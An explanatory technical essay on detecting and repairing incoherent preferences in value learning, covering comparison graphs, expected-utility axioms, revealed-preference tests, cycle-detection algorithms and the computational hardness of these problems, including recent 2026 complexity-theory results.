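# Computational limits on finding and repairing incoherent preferences in value learning

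## Comparisons, coherence and computational hardness

Value learning means using human choices, ratings or comparisons to infer what an AI system should pursue. Its most familiar use is in training chatbots. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers use those marks to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict human preference. Scoring answers this way assumes that preferences can be ranked in order, but people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can represent that cycle.

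Part of the work of finding such contradictions and deciding what to do about them is easy for a computer, even with millions of comparisons. For other parts, no known method finishes in reasonable time on every input, and there are good reasons to think none exists. Distinguishing the easy parts from the hard ones requires some terms from decision theory to describe the preferences and some from complexity theory to describe the difficulty.

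### From choices to a comparison graph

The simplest data are pairwise choices: a person sees two options and picks one. Purchases are less direct. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable at the day's prices has in effect chosen the first over the second. Ratings yield comparisons too, since an answer with four stars beats an answer with two, though equal stars give no verdict. (One person's ratings from a single sitting cannot contradict each other, because the stars are already in order. Trouble starts when the same person rates the same answers again a week later, or when a developer mixes raters who use the scale differently.)

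A comparison graph represents each option as a point and each recorded comparison as an arrow from the preferred option to the other. If every pair of options has exactly one arrow, the graph is a tournament, as in a round-robin competition without draws. A chain of arrows that returns to its start is a cycle, and a cycle of three options is a cyclic triple. A comparison graph without cycles is coherent, meaning that at least one ordering of the options fits every arrow.

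niplav, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, uses such graphs to model inconsistent preferences. In that model a missing arrow means that the person does not rank the two options at all, while arrows in both directions mean that the person finds them equally good. Real data blur the distinction, since a missing arrow usually just means that nobody asked.

Coherence rarely arises by chance. Five options form ten pairs, which gives 1,024 possible tournaments, of which 120 are coherent, one for each ordering. With ten options, only about one tournament in ten million is coherent. If a person's choices among ten options are coherent, this isn't due to luck, and the person presumably has an ordering in mind.

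### Transitivity, completeness and independence

Decision theorists usually state coherence as a list of axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options the person finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. In a tournament, transitivity means having no cycles, because if A beats B and B beats C, the arrow between A and C either points from A to C or completes a cycle. In a graph with gaps, the data can have no cycles and still fail transitivity because the arrow from A to C is missing.

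niplav points out that these two axioms are the only ones a person can violate when the options are certain. Two more apply when the options include lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Independence requires that a person who prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, they consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

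People violate independence in a well-known experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Many prefer a certain one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two questions differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is one million in the first question and nothing in the second. By independence, anyone who prefers the certain million should therefore also prefer the 11% chance of one million.

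John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s what the four axioms buy together. A person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy all of them has a utility function $U$, a number for each outcome, such that the value of any lottery is its average utility:

$$U(\text{lottery}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes } x} p(x)\, U(x).$$

The person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, and the theorem gives these utilities sizes as well as an order. Suppose A is best, C is worst, and the person finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B must have utility 0.7. The ordering alone would allow any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.01. Only the zero point and the unit are set by convention, as with temperature scales. A learner that acts under uncertainty needs these sizes, and the absence of cycles in its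 data is not enough to determine them. Coherence in the expected-utility sense requires all four axioms and is therefore much stronger than the absence of cycles.

The traditional argument for caring about incoherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap to a preferred option. Starting with A, they pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They now have A again and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An agent that always follows a utility function can't be exploited this way, because each swap would have to raise its utility, but the cycle ends with the option it started with. A pump may extract little from an agent whose inconsistencies are small.

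### Where cycles come from

Random errors alone can produce cycles in a person's answers, even when their preferences are coherent. Suppose a person has a true ordering of the options but answers each comparison wrongly with probability $p$, independently each time. Of the eight ways to answer the three questions about a triple, two form a cycle. Their probabilities are $p(1-p)^2$ and $p^2(1-p)$, which add up to $p(1-p)$. At an error rate of 10%, the expected share of cyclic triples is 9%, or about eleven of the 120 triples among ten options.

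Cycles can also arise without any mistake, when the context or motive changes between questions. Someone choosing a flat may truthfully prefer A to B on rent, B to C on daylight and C to A on the journey to work. Delay can also produce cycles. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience, divides the value of a reward $t$ days away by $1 + kt$. With $k = 0.2$, 100 today is worth 100 and 110 tomorrow is worth only about 92, so the person takes the 100. If both rewards are delayed by a month, their values become 14.3 and 15.3, and the person prefers to wait for the 110. niplav notes that experimenters have observed such reversals in people and pigeons. In a graph that ignores dates, the two answers form a cycle, with arrows in opposite directions between the same two points.

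The remaining source of incoherence is pooling different people's preferences. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Each ranking is coherent, but majority voting produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

The right response to a cycle depends on which of these produced it. An error should be corrected, while a shift of motive may be worth keeping by learning a separate ordering for each context. A disagreement between people calls for a rule about whose wishes give way. But the arrows look the same in every case. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann also showed in 2018 that it is impossible in general to separate what a person wants from the person's biases using choices alone. In niplav's summary, any action fits a preference for that action just as well as it fits a systematic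 bias toward it. A learner therefore needs assumptions about how people err before it can treat a cycle as a mistake.

### Five options, ten comparisons

A small example is useful for trying out methods. Suppose a person has compared five draft answers, A to E, two at a time, with these results:

| Option | Preferred to | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | A, D | 2 |
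| D | E | 1 |
| E | C | 1 |

Every pair is compared once, so the comparisons form a tournament. They are incoherent because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. C, D and E also form a cycle, since C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C. Still, the data are far from noise. A and B both beat D and E, so a reader who had to guess would probably put A or B at the top and D or E at the bottom. C is harder to place because it beats A but loses to E.

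### Easy problems and hard ones

With five options, a person or a computer can check all 120 orderings to find the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons. But twenty options have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, and a computer that tested a billion of them each second would need 77 years. The number of comparisons grows far more slowly, to only 190 for twenty options, so a method that goes through the comparisons a few times stays fast even when checking every ordering is impractical.

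Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. This definition is generous, since it also allows $n^{100}$ steps.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" in polynomial time, whether or not it could have found one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on two complexity theorists' blog, Computational Complexity, illustrates the difference between checking and finding with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, which is easy for a computer. But nobody knows a way to find such a group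 that is much faster than trying all groups of 300, and with three billion users the number of groups has more than 2,000 digits.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is to find a reduction, which is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new instance solves the old. The standard starting point is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause, such as "x or y or not z", has at most three variables. Reductions connect tens of thousands of problems in this way. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method if P equals NP, and otherwise no NP-hard problem has one.

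PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and its complete problems are the hardest in it. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in certain board games. A winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, so there is generally no short solution to check. Even a proof that P equals NP would not by itself make these problems easy.

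When a problem is NP-hard, one can settle for an answer that is close to the best. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its answer can be worse than the best one. In Vertex Cover, a standard example, the task is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple method comes within a factor of two. It picks any link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until no such link is left. The picked links share no endpoints, and any solution must include at least one end of each, so the method chooses at most twice as many points as necessary.

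NP-hardness, like the approximation ratio, concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that is right on every input, but it doesn't determine how hard typical inputs are. If a person gets one comparison in ten wrong, nine in ten arrows in the resulting graph agree with a single ordering, and such a graph may well be much easier to repair than one built to be difficult. But good results on typical data don't guarantee good results on other data, which matters if someone has a reason to feed the learner misleading comparisons.

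### The assumptions in December 2026

Claims of hardness rest on unproved assumptions, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems changed the standing of two of them.

P versus NP is still open. On 3 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Computational Complexity called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is less sure that a solution is far off. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, report that a day later he wrote that he now felt a proof was "not far". If he is right,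 every result of the form "no polynomial-time method unless P = NP" will hold unconditionally. A proof that P equals NP would be a much greater upset, though it need not come with an algorithm fast enough to use.

The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns networks in which every point must get one of $R$ labels, and every link has a rule that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition. If some labelling satisfies every rule, finding one is easy, because guessing one point's label determines the labels of everything connected to it, so each connected part needs at most $R$ guesses. If the best labelling breaks even 1% of the rules, labels derived this way soon go wrong. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard even to distinguish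 networks in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules from networks in which no labelling satisfies more than a tiny share.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, gives the exact statement. For every fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and ½, there is a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to Unique Games with a fixed set of labels. If the formula has a solution, some labelling satisfies at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the rules. If it has none, no labelling satisfies more than a share $\delta$. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

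For two decades, researchers proved that various problems were hard to approximate if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Those results now require only the assumption that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that together they show it is NP-hard, for a whole range of optimisation problems, to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the main general tools for approximation. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026), which contains a recent example, studies how to choose values for variables so as to break as few constraints as possible when every group of a given number of variables has a constraint, much as every pair has a comparison in a tournament. For one family of these problems, the proof that approximation within any constant factor is hard had depended on the conjecture.

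Several important consequences do not need the new theorem. The same release has direct proofs, built on older results, that no polynomial-time method for Vertex Cover can guarantee a fixed ratio below two unless P = NP. The simple method above is therefore essentially the best possible. Another direct proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* rules out every constant ratio for the problem of deleting the fewest points from a directed graph so that no cycle remains. This problem is closely related to repairing preferences by dropping comparisons.

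The Exponential Time Hypothesis went the other way. P ≠ NP only rules out polynomial time, and a method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would be compatible with it. To get sharper lower bounds, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that 3SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Hundreds of papers built on this. It is false. OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent one, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model had found Anthropic's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms run in time

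$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, record. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so NP-hardness results are untouched.

The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms bring no speedup in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. (The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.) Szeider also checked the formal statement behind OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it states the result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough for the refutation. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*,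 improved the construction of Anthropic's algorithm and still found that it overtakes the best older methods only at about $2^{420}$ clauses, for formulas with as many clauses as variables. For general formulas, the estimate is $2^{8.6 \cdot 10^9}$ variables.

The loss is theoretical, because a lower bound whose proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer has a valid premise and cannot be cited as it stands. Many such bounds survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It states that satisfiability for formulas of length $L$, with clauses of any width, has no algorithm that runs in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. For Vertex Cover on $n$ points, the old hypothesis excluded every running time of the form $2^{o(n)}$, and the replacement excludes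 $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$. The power of $n$ in the exponent drops by an arbitrarily small amount, and the new bound still depends on an unproved hypothesis.

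## Checking comparisons for cycles

A computer can check a comparison graph for cycles by visiting each option and each comparison only a fixed number of times, so checking a graph with a million options and ten million comparisons takes seconds.

### Topological sorting and components

Topological sorting builds an ordering from the top. It repeatedly takes an option that no remaining option beats, puts it next in the ordering, and deletes it along with its arrows. If every option can be placed this way, the ordering fits every comparison. If the method stops early, each remaining option loses to another remaining option. The remaining options must then contain a cycle, because repeatedly stepping from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an option already visited.

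The method gets stuck immediately on the five draft answers because each one loses to another: A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D and E both lose to A. Stepping backwards from A leads to C, then B, then A again, which gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If the person had preferred A to C and C to E, the method would have removed A, B, C, D and E in that order and finished.

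Topological sorting shows that a cycle exists, but identifying all the comparisons that lie on cycles requires finding the graph's strongly connected components. A component is a largest possible group of options in which a path of arrows leads from each option to every other. Every cycle lies inside one component, and every arrow between two options in the same component lies on a cycle, because some path leads back. A graph is therefore free of cycles exactly when each component consists of a single option.

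Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all components in one pass. It follows arrows as far as they go and groups options together whenever an arrow leads back to the current path. Starting at A, it goes to B and then to C, whose arrow to A puts the three in one group. From C it also goes to D and then to E, whose arrow back to C adds D and E to the group. All five drafts therefore form one component, so each of the ten answers lies on at least one cycle.

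If the person had answered just one comparison differently, preferring C to E, the components would be A, B and C together, then D alone, then E alone. A learner could then rank D fourth and E last without contradiction, and would only have to resolve the order of A, B and C.

### Counting cyclic triples

Any tournament that contains a cycle also contains a cyclic triple. If a longer cycle begins with X over Y and Y over Z, the tournament also includes a comparison between X and Z. If Z beats X, the three form a cyclic triple. If X beats Z, leaving out Y gives a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually gives a cyclic triple.

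The number of cyclic triples follows from the win counts alone. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with $s$ wins does so in $s(s-1)/2$ triples, so for $n$ options with win counts $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the number of cyclic triples is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The mathematical paper *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) credits this count to Kendall and Babington Smith. The five drafts have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 triples without a cycle. There are ten triples in all, so three are cyclic: ABC, CDE and ACE. (The last is easy to overlook in the table. A beats E, E beats C, and C beats A.)

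Among $n$ options, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is $(n^3-n)/24$ when $n$ is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ when $n$ is even. Five options can have at most five cyclic triples out of ten, and ten options can have at most 40 out of 120. As $n$ grows, the maximum approaches a quarter of all triples, which is also the average share for someone who decides each comparison by tossing a coin.

None of this holds when some pairs of options have not been compared. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, but A was never compared with C, nor B with D. These four options form a cycle that contains no cyclic triple. The component method is the right one for incomplete data.

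### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

Checking purchase data takes a little more care because of ties. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the shopper must find the chosen basket at least as good. If the other basket would have cost strictly less, the shopper must strictly prefer the chosen one, since otherwise they could have bought the other and spent the difference on something else. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. It allows a cycle made up only of ties, because the shopper may find all the baskets in it equally good.

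Suppose bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four loaves and one cheese for 9 when one loaf and four cheeses would have cost 6. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one loaf and four cheeses for 9 when the first week's basket would have cost 6. These choices are a violation because each basket is strictly preferred to the other.

*Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues) expresses such axioms using a graph with one point per purchase. An arrow's length is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of the chosen basket, so it is zero for a tie and negative for a strict preference. GARP means that no cycle has negative total length. The strong axiom of revealed preference excludes every cycle, including those made up only of ties, and the weak axiom excludes only cycles of two arrows.

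GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. In the form given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, it concerns $N$ purchases, where the shopper bought quantities $q_k$ at prices $p_k$. GARP holds exactly when some utility function that always increases with more of any good fits all the purchases. Both conditions are also equivalent to the existence of numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that, for every pair of purchases $k$ and $s$,

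$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (q_s - q_k).$$

One can read $\phi_k$ as the utility of basket $k$ and $\lambda_k$ as the utility of an extra unit of money at purchase $k$. For the bread and cheese, the inequalities are $\phi_2 - \phi_1 \le -3\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1 - \phi_2 \le -3\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive.

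When the numbers do exist, they yield an explicit utility function,

$$U(q) = \min_{k} \left[ \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (q - q_k) \right].$$

This function is continuous and concave, which means roughly that extra goods bring diminishing returns. If any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a continuous and concave one fits too, so no finite record of purchases can show that a shopper's utility has jumps or increasing returns. Many other functions fit equally well. Krishnamurthy stresses that the data determine a set of utility functions, so a learner that picks one of them is relying on an assumption that the data don't supply.

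Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, uses the component method to test GARP directly. He draws the graph, finds its components, and looks for a strict arrow between two purchases in the same component. The data violate GARP exactly when such an arrow exists. With a fixed number of goods, this takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ purchases. The older procedure, which first works out every indirect preference, usually takes on the order of $n^3$. PrefGraph's *Under the Hood*, the documentation of a software library for such tests, puts the speedup at a factor of 1,000 for 10,000 purchases. It also describes the $n^2$ bound as provably tight, but the lower bound Smeulders proved is only of order $n \log n$, so a faster test may still exist.

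Additional requirements on the utility function can make the question computationally hard. One is separability, which means that the shopper ranks combinations of some goods in the same way whatever else is in the basket. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) notes that testing for separability is NP-complete, but solves a different problem in polynomial time. A respondent answers the same survey several times under different constraints, and the algorithm tests whether the answers fit a utility function with an unknown ideal point. The location of that point determines which way each constraint pushes the respondent, and $n$ rounds have $2^n$ conceivable patterns of directions. He and Hu prove that with $m$ questions, at most $2(m+1)n$ patterns can occur when the ideal point is not one of the recorded answers. Their algorithm lists these patterns,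 adds each recorded answer as a possible ideal point, and runs a GARP test for each candidate.

### Choices between lotteries

Preferences over lotteries can be free of cycles and still fit no expected-utility function. The Allais choices are two comparisons with no lottery in common, so topological sorting finds no cycle. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, does find the conflict with expected utility.

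The unknowns are the utilities of the outcomes. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. A person who prefers the certain million to the first gamble has $u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.89u_1 + 0.01u_0$, or

$$0.11u_1 - 0.10u_5 - 0.01u_0 > 0.$$

A person who prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million has $0.10u_5 + 0.90u_0 > 0.11u_1 + 0.89u_0$, or

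$$-0.11u_1 + 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0 > 0.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so no utilities satisfy both.

The same procedure works for any number of choices, with one inequality for each. Linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, but multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes none of the preferences, so one can replace "greater than 0" with "at least 1". Krishnamurthy does the same with the condition $\lambda_k > 0$ in Afriat's inequalities. An algorithm can then find suitable utilities, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. If none exist, it can also prove this by giving weights on the choices that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction. In the Allais case both weights are 1. An ordinary cycle is a special case. If A over B means $u_A - u_B \ge 1$, adding the inequalities around a cycle of A, B and C gives $0 \ge 3$.

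The program may also show that a consistent set of answers reveals little about a person's utilities. If someone takes the certain million and then the 11% chance of one million, both choices give the same inequality. With the utility of nothing set to 0 and that of five million set to 1, the two answers imply only that one million has a utility above 10/11.

### Testing from a sample

All these methods assume that the comparisons already exist. When each one takes a person's time, a developer may want to check for incoherence before collecting them all. A simple way is to pick three options at random, ask for the three comparisons among them, and repeat. If 1% of all triples are cyclic, 299 random triples include at least one cyclic triple with 95% probability, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. That takes at most 897 questions, however many options there are, while comparing every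 pair of 1,000 options takes 499,500.

If none of the 299 triples is cyclic, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all triples are, but would also like to know how far the preferences are from a coherent ordering. The fraction of cyclic triples gives a simple lower bound on that distance. Making the tournament coherent requires reversing at least one arrow in every cyclic triple, and each arrow belongs to only $n-2$ triples. So if 1% of triples are cyclic, at least a third of 1% of the comparisons must be reversed.

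*Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) proves the other direction. A tournament on $n$ options is $\varepsilon$-far from an ordering if making it coherent requires reversing at least $\varepsilon n^2$ arrows. Every such tournament has at least $c\varepsilon^2 n^3$ cyclic triples, for some constant $c > 0$, so checking a number of random triples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to find one.

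The square in this bound is unavoidable. Suppose the options form three equal groups, each ordered internally, and every option in the first group beats every option in the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. About 22% of the comparisons need reversing, and about 22% of the triples are cyclic. If the options are instead split into ten equal blocks, each arranged internally as three such groups, and every option in a higher-ranked block beats every option in a lower one, only 2.2% of the comparisons need reversing, but the share of cyclic triples falls to 0.22%. With a hundred blocks, the figures are 0.22% and 0.0022%. *Large unavoidable subtournaments* (Long, 2015) also uses this construction, and proves that every large tournament far from an ordering contains a sizeable copy of the three-group pattern.

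The constants are also too weak for practical use. Fox and Sudakov show that $27\sqrt{nt}$ reversals are always enough to remove $t$ cyclic triples. If 1% of the triples are cyclic, the bound is about $1.1n^2$ reversals, more than twice the number of comparisons. Since reversing half of the comparisons always suffices, the bound is informative only when fewer than about 0.05% of triples are cyclic. Fox and Sudakov did not seriously try to find the best constants, so the number of reversals needed is probably smaller, but 299 clean triples still guarantee much less than one might hope.

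With sparse data, even this kind of guarantee nearly disappears. Michael Bender and Dana Ron showed in 2002 that a test that can look up any pair in a full table needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ look-ups. Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, study graphs in which each option has only a few comparisons, and tests that can look up which options a given option beat but not which options beat it. They prove that for any exponent below 1, such as 0.99, there is a fixed share of bad comparisons at which every such test needs at least on the order of $n^{0.99}$ look-ups, which is almost the whole graph. Chen and Randolph (2019), in *A Lower Bound on Cycle-Finding in Sparse Digraphs*, had proved a lower bound of about $n^{5/9}$ for tests that must output an actual cycle.

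This is because a sparse graph may have only long cycles, in which case any small part of it looks like a branching tree. Czumaj and colleagues hide the cyclic part among regions that look almost the same but have no cycles. They also rule out exploring outwards level by level from a few starting points, a natural candidate for a faster test.

This bound matters little to a developer who already has the data, since reading all of it takes only linear time. Missing comparisons are a bigger problem. If the person in the running example had never compared A with C or C with E, the other eight comparisons would all fit the ordering A, B, C, D, E. In the extreme case where each option appears in only one comparison, no cycle can occur, whatever the raters prefer, so passing the cycle check is no evidence of coherence.

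### Noisy answers

People may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a single cycle could be an accident. Repeated answers allow a test of whether choice probabilities are transitive. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that a person chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least ½, then so is $p_{AC}$. Under the same condition, the moderate version requires $p_{AC}$ to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two, and the strong version at least as large as the larger. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that each version implies the weaker ones. The Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, satisfies all three.

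Most tests assume that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. If they find none, there may just be too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and tests whether the data rule this out. For every triple, the test measures how strongly the data contradict each of the two possible cycles. The test statistic is the smallest of these values. It must exceed about 4.23 to conclude at the 5% level that weak transitivity holds, regardless of the number of options.

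An example with three options shows how much data the test needs. Suppose the answers favour A over B, B over C and A over C, each by 60 to 40 in 100 comparisons. Reversing just the preference between A and C would turn this ordering into a cycle, so the result depends on the evidence for that pair. The statistic is 4.03, just short of the threshold. A split of 61 to 39 in each pair gives 4.88, which passes. If the splits were 55 to 45, the test would need about 420 comparisons per pair.

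Toyoda proves that the test eventually detects transitivity if $n\Delta^2$ grows faster than $\log m$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per pair, $m$ the number of options and $\Delta$ the distance of the true probabilities from the nearest violation. The number of comparisons needed per pair therefore grows slowly with the number of options, but quadruples when the margin $\Delta$ is halved. His simulations use 3, 10 or 15 options and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. With 15 options, that means 10,500 to 94,500 answers, far more than one person will give. In the hardest case for the test, its false positive rate stayed close to 5%. The rate for an earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues went well above 5% in that case, because its guarantee holds only if no pair is close to evenly split. However, the earlier test generally detected transitivity more often than Toyoda's when the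 margins were small.

Another way to model variable answers is to suppose that the person always has a coherent ordering in mind, but not always the same one. This mixture model implies the triangle inequality $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$ for every three options. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* explains that with up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient for the mixture model to hold, and that neither this model nor weak transitivity implies the other. For example, a person who is equally likely to have the ordering ABC, BCA or CAB in mind chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which fits the mixture model but violates weak transitivity. Probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality.

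The mixture model is practical to test when there are only a few options. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* used five items and 15 choices for each of the ten pairs. New kinds of inequality appear beyond five options, and Smeulders reports more than 87,000 inequalities for seven options and more than 480 million for eight. The test is NP-hard in general, so allowing one person to switch between orderings makes an easy problem intractable.

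The choice of test can change who counts as incoherent. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, by Kalenscher and colleagues, for sorting participants with an ad hoc index that was not based on a model of choice. Their commentary reclassified the same participants using weak transitivity and the mixture model.

Choices from larger menus raise one more question. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option to a menu leaves the relative chances of the existing options unchanged. If A is twice as likely as B when only those two are available, it stays twice as likely when C joins them. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus assumes exactly this. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that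 a test covering every possible menu of $n$ options needs, up to a constant factor, at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\; 2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\, \delta^2}$$

observed choices, where $\delta$ is the smallest departure from independence that the test must detect. Every two additional options roughly double this number. The difficulty is that the number of menus grows exponentially and a violation may be spread thinly over them, and if the data leave out some menus entirely, the violation may occur only there.

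If every choice is between two options, the bound falls to $n/\delta^2$, again up to a constant. Independence then means that the Bradley–Terry model fits. Seshadri and Ugander give no test that achieves this bound, so they leave open whether so few choices are enough.

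## Checking preferences stated as rules or explained by several motives

Topological sorting is fast when the comparisons are already listed. But people also state preferences as rules, such as "if the meal is fish, I prefer white wine", and one rule can imply billions of comparisons. A different difficulty is checking whether two or three orderings, or a random mixture of many, could explain a person's choices when no single ordering is expected to fit.

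### Rules and the graphs they imply

A conditional preference rule specifies which value of one feature a person prefers when a condition holds, other things being equal. It directly compares only outcomes that differ in just that feature, and any other comparisons follow by transitivity. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a set of such rules that ranks the values of every feature in every situation.

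Suppose a diner chooses between fish and meat, white and red wine, and dessert or no dessert, giving eight possible meals. The diner prefers white wine if the main course is fish, red wine if it is meat, fish if the wine is white, meat if the wine is red, and dessert in every case. Each of the first four rules implies two arrows, one between meals with dessert and one between meals without, and the dessert rule implies four. The 12 arrows cover every pair of meals that differ in a single feature. The graph has no cycle, and two meals are unbeaten: fish with white wine and dessert, and meat with red wine and dessert.

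Now suppose the diner wants a contrast when choosing the main course, and so prefers meat with white wine and fish with red. Starting from fish with red wine, the diner improves the meal by switching to white wine, then to meat, then to red wine, and finally to fish, returning to the original meal. No two of these rules contradict each other directly, and the cycle appears only when one follows all four.

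With 40 yes-or-no features there are about $10^{12}$ outcomes, and a rule with a single condition implies about 275 billion arrows between them. A computer processing a billion arrows a second would need about six hours to go through a full graph of this size. With 60 features it would need about 1,100 years, although the rules might still fit on a page.

### Why consistency is PSPACE-complete

There is probably no general way around this. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that deciding whether a CP-net is free of cycles is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm that guesses one improvement after another only has to remember the outcome it started from and the current one. (A classical theorem shows that an ordinary computer can simulate such guessing without needing much more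 memory.)

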